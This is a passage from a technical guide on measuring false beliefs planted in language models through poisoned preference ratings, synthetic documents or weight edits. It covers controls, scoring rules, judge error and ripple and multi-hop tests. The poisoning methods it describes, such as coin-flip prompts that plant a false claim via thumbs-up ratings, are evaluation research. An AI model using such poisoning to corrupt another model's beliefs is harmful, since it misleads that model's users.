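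This comparison cannot separate the effect of the planted ratings from that of the rest of the tuning. Training on thousands of ordinary ratings can change a model's tone, answer length and willingness to guess, and any of these changes could make a planted answer more or less common. Hilel and colleagues noticed a slight effect on general ability when they added ordinary ratings, but not when they added planted ones. Comparing the planted model with a *control model*, which gets the same training without the planted examples, separates the two effects. If the planted run uses 1,800 ordinary ratings and 200 planted ones, the control should use 2,000 ordinary ratings so that both models take the same number of training steps.

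A stricter control also matches the form of the planted examples. Hilel and colleagues prompted the model to flip a coin and give either the false statement or the true one, depending on the result. Two hundred such prompts might change a model in ways unrelated to the claim. Coin-flip prompts about a harmless subject would reproduce those changes without planting the claim. Another option is to keep the planted prompts and answers but assign the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings at random, which shows how much of the change comes from approval and how much from training on text about the subject.

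The next comparison is a model trained on a true fact that it gets wrong before training. This fact matches the false one in form, kind of prompt and number of ratings. If the two facts spread equally far, the spread probably reflects what this training does with any new fact. If the true one spreads further, the model's other knowledge may have limited the spread of the false one. The match is never perfect, because pretraining may have left traces of the true fact that the model cannot recall when asked.

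Slocum and colleagues used this control when they looked for signs of disbelief inside a model. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use the model's internal activations to tell true statements from false ones. When they left the planted true facts out of the probes' training data, the probes picked out some of the planted false facts more easily. Part of what those probes detected may therefore have been a trace of artificial training rather than falsehood.

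Planting the same fact by another method also helps. Without that comparison, if the model doesn't apply the claim to its consequences, nobody can tell whether preference tuning is a weak way to plant it or the claim is hard to fit with everything else the model knows. Slocum and colleagues planted the same claims with a persuasive prompt, with synthetic document finetuning (SDF), and with AlphaEdit, which changes the weights directly but only in directions meant to preserve existing knowledge. The prompt is easy to add and changes no weights, so it shows which consequences the model can work out when told the claim. If the model can't work one out even then, we can learn little about the training from its failure on the same question afterward.

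These methods also differ in their training data. Slocum and colleagues normally used 40,000 documents per claim, each about 500 tokens long. When they generated the same number of documents from fewer distinct prompts, the model's answers to direct questions hardly changed, but it applied the claim much less in indirect tests. Comparing SDF with training on a few hundred near-identical ratings would therefore not show whether a difference came from the method or from the variety of the text.

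Supervised fine-tuning on exactly the answers that raters approved, for the same number of steps, is a closer match. It should train on the answers alone, as preference tuning does. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments with synthetic chats, training only on the assistant's side planted facts less well than training on both sides, so training on the user's side too would give supervised fine-tuning an unfair advantage.

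| Compare the planted model with | What this rules out as the explanation |
|---|---|
| The model before tuning | The model already gave this answer |
| A control model | Ordinary ratings or extra training caused the change |
| A model given a matched true fact | Any new fact, true or false, would have had this effect |
| The same fact planted by supervised fine-tuning or SDF | This particular fact is unusually easy or hard to plant |

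Testing only one number of planted examples can mislead. Slocum and colleagues trained on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, and belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000, so stopping at 500 might have made the method look ineffective. For ratings, a tester could use 0, 50, 200 and 800 planted examples while keeping the total number of examples fixed. The number of distinct examples matters separately from the number of training steps. For one implausible claim, cutting the distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000 and repeating them to keep the number of steps the same lowered belief from 80 to 50 per cent, but belief in more plausible claims hardly fell.

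Each setting also needs several random seeds, because two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce different models. A seed fixes the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples.

### Ways to score an answer

If the tester can read the model's probabilities, the most sensitive score compares the planted answer with the old one:

$$S = \ln \pi_\theta(y_{\text{planted}} \mid x) - \ln \pi_\theta(y_{\text{old}} \mid x)$$

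This score detects shifts too small to change the model's replies, and it has no noise from randomly sampling answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. In that example, using the probabilities instead of grading one sampled answer per question cuts the variance of the average score by two thirds.

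But $S$, like the DPO loss, only compares the two answers. Suppose training raises the probability of "Rome" from 0.01 to 0.02 and lowers that of "Paris" from 0.90 to 0.015. $S$ rises from −4.5 to +0.3, and a two-way test now shows a preference for Rome, although the model would say "Rome" only once in fifty replies. The tester should therefore report both probabilities as well as $S$. Long answers also tend to have lower probabilities than short ones, so the two options should be about the same length.

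Hilel and colleagues' results suggest that the planted answer is easier for a model to give in multiple choice than in a free reply. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, offered four options: the new answer, the old answer, an unrelated answer and "uncertain". These options let a tester distinguish a model that has learned the new answer from one that has only lost the old one.

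The share of replies that choose each option, or none, is more informative than a single score because a low score can have different causes. Guessing would score 0.25 on four-option questions, yet five of the editing methods Jung and colleagues tried scored 0.01 or less on one model. Some of those methods had damaged the model so badly that it produced only symbols or repeated words. With another, the model kept choosing the old answer.

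Teacher forcing is common in model editing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes it as joining the question to a given answer and predicting all the answer's tokens in a single pass. If the target answer $y^*$ has $L$ tokens, the score is the share that the model predicts correctly when the earlier ones are already in place:

$$\text{TF} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_v\, \pi_\theta(v \mid x,\, y^*_{<j}) = y^*_j\Big]$$

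The bracket equals 1 when the most likely token $v$ is the right one and 0 otherwise. If the target is "Rome Italy" and each word is one token, a model that would have answered "Paris France" gets the first token wrong. It then receives "Rome" as the preceding text and predicts "Italy", so it scores 0.5 without believing any part of the claim. This may help explain why, before any editing, the new answers scored 0.200 under teacher forcing in Jung and colleagues' main collection and 0.331 in a second collection.

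In free generation, the model continues from its own tokens, so a wrong first word makes the rest of the answer go wrong, as it would for a user. Jung and colleagues count a reply as correct if it contains the target text. This rule is easy to automate, but it would also accept "The Eiffel Tower is not in Rome".

They also use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. A model that gives "Rome" a probability of 0.45 and "Paris" 0.55 would never say "Rome", so greedy decoding would hide a large change in the model. Miller advises against lowering the randomness of sampling just to reduce noise, since this changes the behaviour under study and can make the average less precise. Several replies per question at the model's normal setting give a better estimate of what users will see.

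The last option is to have another language model judge each reply. The judge can recognise a paraphrase or denial that text matching would miss, but it also makes mistakes.

### How much the scoring rule changes the result

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six editing methods on questions that the unedited models had answered wrongly. On direct questions across three models, the methods averaged 95.6 per cent under the usual editing evaluation, but 38.9 per cent when the models had to answer as they would for a user.

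To find the cause, Yang and colleagues changed parts of the evaluation separately, using Llama-3-8B and 3,000 questions. The table below combines their results in sequence, and each row includes the changes from the rows above it. FT-M fine-tunes one layer, ROME is a refined version of the method that Meng and colleagues used for the Eiffel Tower, and WISE stores edits in a separate memory.

| Evaluation | FT-M | ROME | WISE |
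|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question, teacher forcing | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.908 |
| Add a task instruction to the question | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.838 |
| Let the model continue from its own tokens | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.592 |
| Have a model judge the answer | 0.751 | 0.783 | 0.482 |
| Let the answer run to its natural end | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.108 |

Teacher forcing inflates the scores, but for all three methods the largest drop comes in the last row, where the evaluation no longer cuts each answer off at the length of the target. One edited model, asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, correctly answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. With the cutoff, this looked like a perfect answer. When testing a planted belief, the rest of the reply also matters because the model may state the claim and then take it back.

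Jung and colleagues found a similar pattern in models with many edits. They changed facts one at a time in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested the model after the last edit. The table compares AlphaEdit with their own method, GLIME.

| Questions and scoring | AlphaEdit | GLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Edited fact, teacher forcing | 0.912 | 0.937 |
| Edited fact, free generation | 0.604 | 0.830 |
| Edited fact, multiple choice | 0.434 | 0.633 |
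| Multi-hop questions, free generation | 0.079 | 0.184 |

The two methods score almost equally under teacher forcing but differ by 23 points in free generation. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AlphaEdit scores higher than the other method under teacher forcing (0.986 vs. 0.958) but lower in free generation (0.201 vs. 0.772).

Scoring accounts for only part of the fall from row to row. For free generation, Jung and colleagues also put the prompt into a question-and-answer format with the model's chat template. Multi-hop questions, which combine the edited fact with another one, are harder however they are scored, and a model can fail them because it lacks the other fact. To isolate the effect of a scoring rule, a tester has to apply two rules to the same questions with the same prompts.

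GLIME teaches each new fact by ordinary training on the new answer, not through preferences. It also includes preference optimization, but the preference pairs come from a public collection and have nothing to do with the edited facts (one example is about premature greying). They are meant to keep the model's general behaviour stable while the edits accumulate.

The unrelated pairs still affected how the model used the edited facts. When Jung and colleagues removed them, the free-generation score on direct questions hardly changed (0.830 to 0.826), but the multiple-choice score fell from 0.633 to 0.014. The locality score, measured in free generation, fell from 0.379 to 0.187. If pairs that never mention a fact can change how widely a model uses it, then a model that learned the fact through supervised fine-tuning should also go through the ordinary preference tuning before anyone compares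 it with a model that learned the fact through preference tuning.

The size of that effect is uncertain. GLIME also retrains the model on a few earlier edits at each step, and removing both this retraining and the preference pairs brought the multiple-choice score back up to 0.313. This irregular pattern suggests that the parts interact or that single runs vary a lot.

The most useful main score for planted beliefs comes from having the model freely generate complete replies at its normal settings and having a judge score them. Log-probabilities are a good addition because they can reveal a shift too small to change any reply. Multiple choice shows whether the model accepts a claim it would not bring up on its own. Teacher forcing is mainly useful for comparing new results with older work on editing.

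### Errors made by a judge

A judge needs a precise rule for mixed replies. When Hilel and colleagues measured how often their coin-flip prompt produced the false claim, they told the judge to count any reply that contained it, even if the reply also gave correct information. This suited their purpose because a thumbs up reinforces the whole reply. In a test of belief, the same rule would count a reply as evidence of belief even if it mentioned the claim only to reject it.

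Replies with no clear answer can also distort the score. Slocum and colleagues discard replies that their judge finds ambiguous. On open-ended questions about recent events, the original model refused to answer half the time and the finetuned model 20 per cent of the time, and the researchers calculated belief only from the remaining replies. In an extreme case, a model might give the planted answer in 10 replies out of 100, the old answer in 5 and no clear answer in 85. Its score would be 67 per cent if the unclear replies were discarded and 10 per cent if they were counted. A tester can avoid this problem by reporting four counts: planted answer, old answer, some other answer and no clear answer.

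Even an evenly balanced error rate distorts a comparison. Suppose a judge recognises 95 per cent of the replies that assert the planted claim and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. If the true rates are 65 per cent for the planted model and 5 per cent for the control, the judge will report

$$0.65 \times 0.95 + 0.35 \times 0.05 = 0.635$$

$$0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.095$$

The difference shrinks from 60 points to 54, and the control's rate nearly doubles. Errors that differ between the models are worse, because they can create a difference where none exists. For example, a tuned model might deny the claim more often, and a careless judge would count those denials as belief.

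People should therefore check samples of replies from every model in the comparison, without knowing which model wrote them. Hilel and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-4o, with human readers on 80 per cent of the replies in their baseline experiments and 20 replies in each of the main ones, and found complete agreement. But they had also used inconsistent verdicts to improve the judge's instructions, so that tuning may partly explain the agreement. Twenty replies is also a small sample, because a judge that is wrong one time in ten would still get all twenty right about 12 per cent of the time.

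Jung and colleagues scored replies by text matching, then rescored the same replies with GPT-4o. GLIME's score fell from 0.830 to 0.775 on direct questions and from 0.800 to 0.746 on reworded ones. A difference of roughly five points between two models could therefore come from the scoring method alone.

### How certain a difference is

Suppose a tester plants 20 claims through ratings and asks 10 questions about each. The planted answer appears in 130 of the 200 replies, or 65 per cent, and in 10 of the control model's 200 replies, or 5 per cent. The net rise is 60 points. If the replies were independent, the margin of error on the 65 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level, would be

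$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{200}} \approx 0.066$$

or about 7 points either way. But ten questions about one claim are not ten independent pieces of evidence. If the model has absorbed the claim, it will tend to give the planted answer to most of them, and if not, to few. Survey researchers face the same problem when they interview several people in one household. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for the cultural values of language models, cites their standard correction, the design effect:

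$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho\,(m - 1)$$

Here $m$ is the number of questions per claim, and $\rho$ is the correlation between replies about the same claim. With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.3$, the design effect is 3.7. The 200 replies carry as much information as about 54 independent ones (200 / 3.7). The margin on the 65 per cent grows from about 7 points to about 13. If the same correlation applies to the control, the margin on the 60-point difference grows from about 7 to about 14.

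A correction of this size is realistic. The margin in the example grows by a factor of 1.9. When Miller corrected standard errors for related questions on real tests, they became 1.9 times as large on a multilingual mathematics test and 3 times as large on a reading test. In practice, the tester doesn't need to guess $\rho$. They can subtract the control's rate from the planted model's rate for each claim, then calculate the average of the 20 differences and its standard error. This also accounts for claims that both models tend to accept.

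Twenty claims are still few. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups, below which standard errors corrected for related questions tend to be too small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested confidence intervals on simulated data. With 100 independent questions, the standard 95 per cent interval contained the true score only 92.5 per cent of the time. With small samples, the interval corrected for related questions also contained the true score less often than it should.

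The standard formula works worst near 0 and 100 per cent, where control models often score. With 54 effective replies, the control's 5 per cent would have a margin of almost 6 points, so the interval would extend below zero. For independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 100 per cent. For related questions, they favour a Bayesian model that accounts for how the questions are grouped. With the effective sample size as a rough input, the Wilson interval runs from about 2 to 14 per cent for the control and from 52 to 76 per cent for the planted model.

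Because of the design effect, adding claims increases the effective sample size more than adding questions about each claim. With 20 claims, doubling the questions from 10 to 20 per claim raises the effective sample size only from 54 to 60, and no number of questions can raise it above 67. Doubling the number of claims to 40, with 10 questions each, raises it to 108. Repeating the same question helps even less than adding new ones, because it reduces only the noise from randomly sampling the model's answers.

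None of these intervals accounts for randomness in training. All 200 replies come from one trained model, and a model from a second run might absorb different claims. When Jung and colleagues repeated their experiment with another seed, the score for free generation on direct questions hardly changed (0.830 to 0.834), but the multiple-choice score fell from 0.633 to 0.579. The results should therefore show each run's average separately, because pooling all the replies would hide how much the runs differ.

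The tester should also choose the main comparison and scoring rule before seeing any results. Four comparison models and five scoring rules give 20 possible tests. If the tests were independent and none of the differences were real, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one would look significant at the 5 per cent level. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for this across all pairs of models, not only the pairs that are reported.

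It also calculates how many questions a test needs to detect a given difference. By the standard formula, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 15 per cent requires about 137 independent replies per model. With a design effect of 3.7, that becomes about 508 replies, or 51 claims with ten questions each. A test with twenty claims is plenty to detect a rise of 60 points on direct questions, but it could easily miss a rise of 10 points in answers about the consequences.

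## Testing whether the planted fact reaches its consequences

A model that answers "Rome" to the trained question may have learned something about the tower, or only how to respond to one sentence. To find out which, a tester can ask for the same fact in different ways, then ask about facts that follow from it, and then ask questions that require combining several facts.

### Asking for the same fact in other ways

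A reworded question keeps the tower's name and changes the rest: "I'm standing at the foot of the Eiffel Tower. Which city am I in?" An alias question replaces the name with a nickname, such as the French one in "Which city is *la dame de fer* in?" A question in another language changes nearly every word: "Dans quelle ville se trouve la tour Eiffel ?" The planted answer is "Rome" each time. Before training, the tester should check that the model answers "Paris" to all of them, because a model that doesn't know the nickname will fail that question regardless of the preference training. Users who rate hundreds of answers will phrase the question in many ways, so the tester should also drop any test question that closely matches a training prompt.

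A reversed question starts from the city, such as "Which wrought-iron tower, once the tallest structure in the world, stands in Rome?" Failing it is only weak evidence that the model lacks the belief, because language models that learn "A is B" often cannot get from B back to A, a weakness called the reversal curse. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) cites earlier work that found it both in pretrained models and in models fine-tuned on made-up facts. The untuned model can probably name the iron tower in Paris, but its training data included many texts that mention the city first, so a fairer comparison is a matched true fact that raters approved in one direction only. If the model can't reverse that fact either, the failure is not due to the planted claim being false.

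### The six RippleEdits criteria

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests what else changes after editing one fact in a model. The table applies the benchmark's six criteria to the Eiffel Tower.

| Criterion | Question | Consistent answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | Italy |
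| Compositionality I | Which river flows through the city where the Eiffel Tower stands? | The Tiber |
| Compositionality II | Which city is home to the tower that houses the restaurant Le Jules Verne? | Rome |
| Subject aliasing | Which city is *la dame de fer* in? | Rome |
| Preservation | Besides Giuseppe Verdi, who helped design the Eiffel Tower? | Maurice Koechlin, among others |
| Relation specificity | What is the Eiffel Tower made of? | Wrought iron |

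Logical generalization relies on rules about relations. Location is transitive, so a tower in Rome is also in Italy. Being a sibling is symmetric, so if Ann is Ben's sibling, Ben is Ann's. Questions that test these rules may be hard because the model already tends to give the old answer ("France") and nothing in the question refers to the changed fact.

Compositionality I questions go from the planted fact to something about the new object, such as from Rome to the Tiber. Compositionality II questions go from another subject to the planted fact, such as from the restaurant to the tower to Rome. We call these *onward* and *inbound* questions, respectively.

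Subject aliasing repeats the edited question with another name for the subject. Preservation applies only to questions with several right answers. A tower stands in one city, so the example in the table assumes a different planted claim, that Verdi helped design the tower, and checks that the model still names the real designers. Relation specificity covers facts about the tower that don't depend on its location. It measures whether the edit damaged those facts, so a tester should report it with the other tests of unrelated answers.

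Cohen and colleagues generated the questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts stored as triples. Their program looks up triples that begin with the new object for onward questions, such as (Rome, river, Tiber), and triples that end with the edited subject for inbound questions, such as (Le Jules Verne, is in, Eiffel Tower). Handwritten templates for 54 relations turn the results into English, and handwritten rules supply the logical consequences. False objects come from other triples with the same relation, so a capital is always replaced by something that could be a capital. The benchmark has 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 false facts about random subjects and 1,000 about popular ones, with an average of 19 to 27 questions per edit, though the abstract gives a total of 5,000 facts.

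Two filters then adapt the test to each model. An edit counts only if the model gives the new answer when asked directly, and a question counts only if the model knew the facts behind it beforehand. For example, before asking about the tower's river, the tester checks that the model can name the river in Rome. The filters left only 29 per cent of the questions for GPT-2 on recent facts and 94 per cent for GPT-3 on popular facts.

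The filtered score measures whether a model combines facts it has, which a test of spread must measure. But it leaves out facts that the training failed to plant. If the training planted only 10 of 100 claims and those 10 spread well, the score would still be high. The tester should therefore also report the share of claims that passed the filters.

### What edited models score

In *SUIT*, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) tested 100 edits about popular subjects on all six criteria. They compared AlphaEdit with MEMIT, an older method that writes facts into several layers at once, and with their own method, SUIT, which confines each edit to the internal directions most relevant to the fact. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

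| Criterion | AlphaEdit | SUIT | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 21.0 | 25.7 | 18.8 |
| Compositionality I (onward) | 48.2 | 49.7 | 25.6 |
| Compositionality II (inbound) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Subject aliasing | 100.0 | 100.0 | 13.1 |
| Preservation | 100.0 | 100.0 | 7.4 |
| Relation specificity | 59.7 | 50.0 | 22.0 |

After AlphaEdit, the model produced the edited fact under every alias but its logical consequences only 21 per cent of the time. With 100 edits, the margin of error on that figure is roughly 8 points either way, so SUIT's 25.7 per cent is not clearly better. Cohen and colleagues found alias scores of at least 86.8 per cent in every setting they tried, including MEMIT on older models. MEMIT's alias score here is far lower, so scores from different set-ups are hard to compare.

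How far a planted fact spreads also depends on its subject. When Cohen and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-J, logical generalization was 53.8 per cent for random subjects and 5.5 per cent for popular ones. They suggest that popular subjects are harder because more facts depend on them. If so, a claim about the Eiffel Tower is a demanding test, and a study that planted claims about obscure villages could overestimate how far claims usually spread.

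*ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether low scores arise because models lack the linking facts, using a variant of MEMIT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Missing knowledge was not the main cause, since logical generalization was 19.3 per cent on the original questions and 19.5 per cent on those whose linking fact the model knew. The model was much better at combining the edited fact with the linking fact when the linking fact was in the prompt than when the model had to recall it. Logical generalization rose to 33.1 per cent, and the combined score for the two kinds of composition rose from 33.2 to 68.4 per cent.

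None of these methods is preference tuning. The closest are two forms of ordinary training that Dong and colleagues also tested, fine-tuning and LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. On the same model, fine-tuning scored 19.2 per cent on logical generalization and LoRA scored 23.7 per cent. Both learn from examples by gradient descent, as preference tuning does, but they don't use rejected answers.

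Some much higher scores come from editing the consequences as well. The method that Dong and colleagues propose uses logical rules to work out what follows from an edit, then writes those facts into the model too. This raised MEMIT's logical generalization from 18.6 to 58.7 per cent. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, define a positive ripple rate, the share of related facts that change as they should:

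$$\text{PRR} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} \mathbf{1}\big[f^{+}(s_i, r_i) = o_i^{*}\big]$$

Here $C$ is the set of related facts, $f^{+}$ is the edited model, $s_i$ and $r_i$ are the subject and relation of one related fact, and $o_i^*$ is its new object. Five editing methods averaged 62.5 per cent on GPT-J. In their main comparison, every method also received related facts to edit, and AlphaEdit reached about 60 per cent on logical generalization, compared with the 21 per cent that Park and colleagues measured. Much of that difference probably comes from telling the model the consequences.

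User ratings can accidentally train the model on a consequence of the planted fact. If users approve the answer "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the capital of Italy", the model is trained on "Italy" and doesn't have to infer it. Testers should search the approved answers for each consequence and score the consequences that appear there separately from those that don't.

### Longer chains of facts

RippleEdits goes no further than two steps from the edited fact. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses multi-hop questions that take two to four facts to answer. A three-fact example is "What is the official language of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" Answering it takes the planted fact that the tower is in Rome, and the facts that Rome is in Italy and that Italy's official language is Italian.

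Zhong and colleagues drew chains of facts from Wikidata and discarded any chain with a fact that GPT-J could not recall. They replaced one or more objects in each remaining chain with false ones, followed the new chain to its end, and kept the item only if the final answer had changed. ChatGPT wrote three versions of each question. The dataset has 9,218 items based on these false edits, and a separate set of 1,868 uses real changes, such as a new head of government. The table shows results for GPT-J in per cent, with the first row scored against the original answers.

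| Model | Edited facts recalled | All facts in the chain recalled | Multi-hop, direct answer | Multi-hop, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

After MEMIT, the model could recall every fact in 91.3 per cent of the chains but answered only 7.0 per cent of the multi-hop questions correctly. Even that score overstates how often the model answers correctly, because an item counts as correct if the model gets any of its three versions right. If each version had an independent 20 per cent chance of success, 49 per cent of items would pass. For planted beliefs, the average over all versions better reflects what a user would see.

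The original benchmark also had wrong answers in its key. Researchers often put the edits for many items into one model, and an edit for one item can change the answer to another. If one item moves the tower to Rome and another moves Rome to Egypt, the official language of the tower's country becomes Arabic, but the key still lists Italian. *DeepEdit* (2024) reports that such conflicts made the answers wrong for 998 of the 3,000 items in the commonly used subset. Zhong and colleagues fixed the subset in September 2024, and Jung and colleagues ran their multi-hop tests on MQuAKE-Remastered, a corrected version of the benchmark. Conflicts between items cannot explain the low scores in the table, because Zhong and colleagues edited the model for one item at a time. Conflicts could affect a study that plants 20 claims in one model, so the tester should check every expected answer against all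 20.

Written reasoning more than doubled ROME's score. Once the model has written "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", it can read "Rome" in its own text and needs to recall only one fact at a time. But it can also reach the right answer through a wrong step. A model that writes "The Eiffel Tower is in Milan, and Milan is in Italy" will answer "Italian" without holding the planted belief. *PokeMQA* (2023) addresses this with hop-wise accuracy, which counts an answer as correct only if every intermediate step is correct too. The tester should ask each question twice, telling the model to answer immediately the first time and to reason first the second time, and should check the steps whenever the model writes them.

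### Combining facts silently

A model that answers immediately has to combine the facts internally. Balesni, Korbak and Evans tested whether models can do this when the facts come from separate training examples. They made up 693 trios of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's birthplace, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 trios, they also trained the models on the combined question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") to teach the skill. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts. All four models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o, learned the separate facts and did well on the combined questions when they reasoned in writing, but did no better than chance when they didn't.

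Balesni and colleagues got a different result when only one of the two facts was new. They taught Llama 3 8B Instruct facts linking fictional people to real things, such as a person whose favourite programming language is Scala, and then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model recalled the new facts more than 99 per cent of the time and the real ones about 65 per cent of the time. It correctly answered roughly 20 per cent of the questions that required both facts without writing out its reasoning. It could also combine two made-up facts to some extent if they had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt.

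The tower is the easier case, because the model learned about Rome and the Tiber in pretraining. Two linked made-up facts would be harder. If raters planted the claims that wags eat an invented fruit and that this fruit grows only in Peru, the model might reproduce each claim and still fail to output where a wag's food comes from. It would be more likely to succeed if one approved answer contained both claims.

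A likely reason is that training teaches the model to say "Rome" without teaching it to treat the tower's city as Rome in later steps. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested this explanation by replacing the internal state of fine-tuned models at the words that describe the linking entity, such as "the city where the Eiffel Tower stands". The replacement was the state that the original model has when it reads the new entity's name. On Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy from 21–28 per cent, depending on the training method, to 54–55 per cent. The model still had the second fact and could use it once the right entity was in place.

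Other work points to the same mismatch. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes failures in which the lower layers represent the linking entity correctly, but the upper layers have mainly learned to turn it into an output. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) restored composition in synthetic experiments by also training the model to map each linking entity to itself. In a theoretical analysis of a simple case, *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) shows that a model that learns separately that A leads to B and B leads to C still can't go directly from A to C.

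This explanation predicts different results for inbound and onward questions. The answer to an inbound question is the planted word itself. Shi found that plain fine-tuning was right 81 to 89 per cent of the time on inbound questions and about 30 per cent of the time on onward ones. AlphaEdit showed the opposite pattern. It was right 2 to 12 per cent of the time when the edited subject was the hidden link and 46 to 53 per cent of the time on onward questions. Park and colleagues also found this pattern for AlphaEdit, which scored zero on inbound questions and 48.2 per cent on onward ones.

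A single multi-hop score therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions. In Shi's test set for Qwen2.5-7B, 241 of the 300 cases ended in the planted object, so plain fine-tuning looked much better overall than it did on onward questions. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates the two kinds of question, with 240 that use the edited fact first and 359 that use it second. Preference tuning also trains the model to produce particular words, so it may behave more like fine-tuning than like AlphaEdit, though nobody has tested this. Onward questions are better evidence of belief, because a model that has only become more likely to output "Rome" won't output "the Tiber".

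Such a model may still answer "Rome" when asked for the river. Between 25 and 56 per cent of the errors Shi examined on onward questions were answers that named the linking entity in this way. A scorer that searches replies for "Rome" would count these errors as correct answers.

### How high the score could have been

A raw score on consequences mixes failure to learn the fact with failure to use it. Suppose the planted model gives the planted answer to 80 per cent of direct questions and knows the linking fact 90 per cent of the time. If the two are independent, it has both facts in

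$$0.80 \times 0.90 = 0.72$$

of cases. If it answers 36 per cent of the onward questions correctly, it has achieved half of what was possible.

Assuming independence makes little difference here. At these rates, the model must have both facts in 70 to 80 per cent of cases, so the result lies between 45 and 51 per cent of the attainable score. The assumption matters much more at lower rates: if both were 50 per cent, the overlap could be anywhere from zero to 50 per cent. The tester can avoid the assumption by counting the items on which the planted model passes both single-fact questions. This count has to be made after training, in case the ratings also damaged the model's recall of facts about Rome.

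The calculation gives a ceiling of about 64 per cent (0.99 × 0.65) for the experiment with fictional people and real programming languages. The observed rate was 20 per cent, a little under a third of that ceiling.

Even this ceiling may be too high, because models often fail to combine facts learned in pretraining. Before editing, GPT-J could recall every fact in the MQuAKE chains but answered only 40.5 per cent of the multi-hop questions correctly. In Shi's experiments, the models recalled 97 to 100 per cent of the new facts and 86 to 91 per cent of the linking facts, so the product of the two rates is at least 83 per cent. On the same chains with their original facts, the unedited models scored only 51 to 54 per cent. The 30 per cent score after fine-tuning is about a third of the product, but 56 to 59 per cent of the unedited models' scores.

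The tester can measure this second ceiling by asking the untuned model which river flows through the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, and counting "the Seine" as correct. This ceiling may be too high, since many texts mention the tower and the Seine together and the model may have memorised the pair, which it could not have done for the planted chain. A tuned model can also exceed the ceiling. When Shi trained models to represent the linking entity as they would when reading its name, the models scored 62 to 71 per cent on onward questions, well above their results with original facts. It is best to report the raw score with both ceilings.

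### Adapting the tests to claims from raters

Raters approve sentences rather than triples, so the tester first has to split each claim into parts. "A wag is an animal from the African jungle" makes at least two claims, that a wag is an animal and that it lives in the African jungle. The tester has to ask about each one directly and separately, because the ratings may have planted only one of them.

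Invented subjects have no entry in Wikidata, so there are no aliases or inbound facts to look up, and no earlier answers to preserve. Onward questions still work because the model can already answer many questions about animals and Africa, but the planted meaning must change the answer. "Does a wag need oxygen?" is useless because a wag in the ordinary sense, a joker, also needs oxygen. "Who would you call to treat an injured wag?" is better because the planted meaning suggests a vet and the ordinary one a doctor. To estimate the ceiling, the tester can ask the same questions about a real but little-known animal, such as the okapi.

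Because wags are invented animals, the model has no old answers about them to compete with the new ones, as it does for the famous tower. If old answers hold back logical generalization on popular subjects, claims about wags should spread more easily than claims about the tower once the model has learned them. Comparing the two at the same rate of direct recall would test this.

If raters plant a headline saying the S&P 500 fell 9 per cent, one consequence is that $1,000 in a fund tracking the index would be worth about $910 afterwards, ignoring fees. The cause of the fall can't be inferred from the headline, nor can its duration unless the headline gives dates. A tester who expects one particular cause would be testing whether the model guessed the same cause.

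### False facts without a single correct set of consequences

The same difficulty affects many simpler claims. Hase and colleagues ask where the British prime minister would live if not at 10 Downing Street, and whether, if the moon were made of cheese, the Apollo missions brought back cheese and told the public it was rock. An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" comes with no source or conversation to help interpret it. What a model should conclude also depends on its other beliefs, which may differ from the tester's. Some consequences are only changes in probability. Learning that an animal is a vertebrate should change the estimated chance that it is venomous, but it is hard to say by how much.

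A claim about a family can have two incompatible consequences. Dong and colleagues give the example of planting the claim that two people are siblings in a model that believes they have different fathers. Either person's father could now be the father of both, so an answer key that accepts only one of them would mark a reasonable answer wrong.

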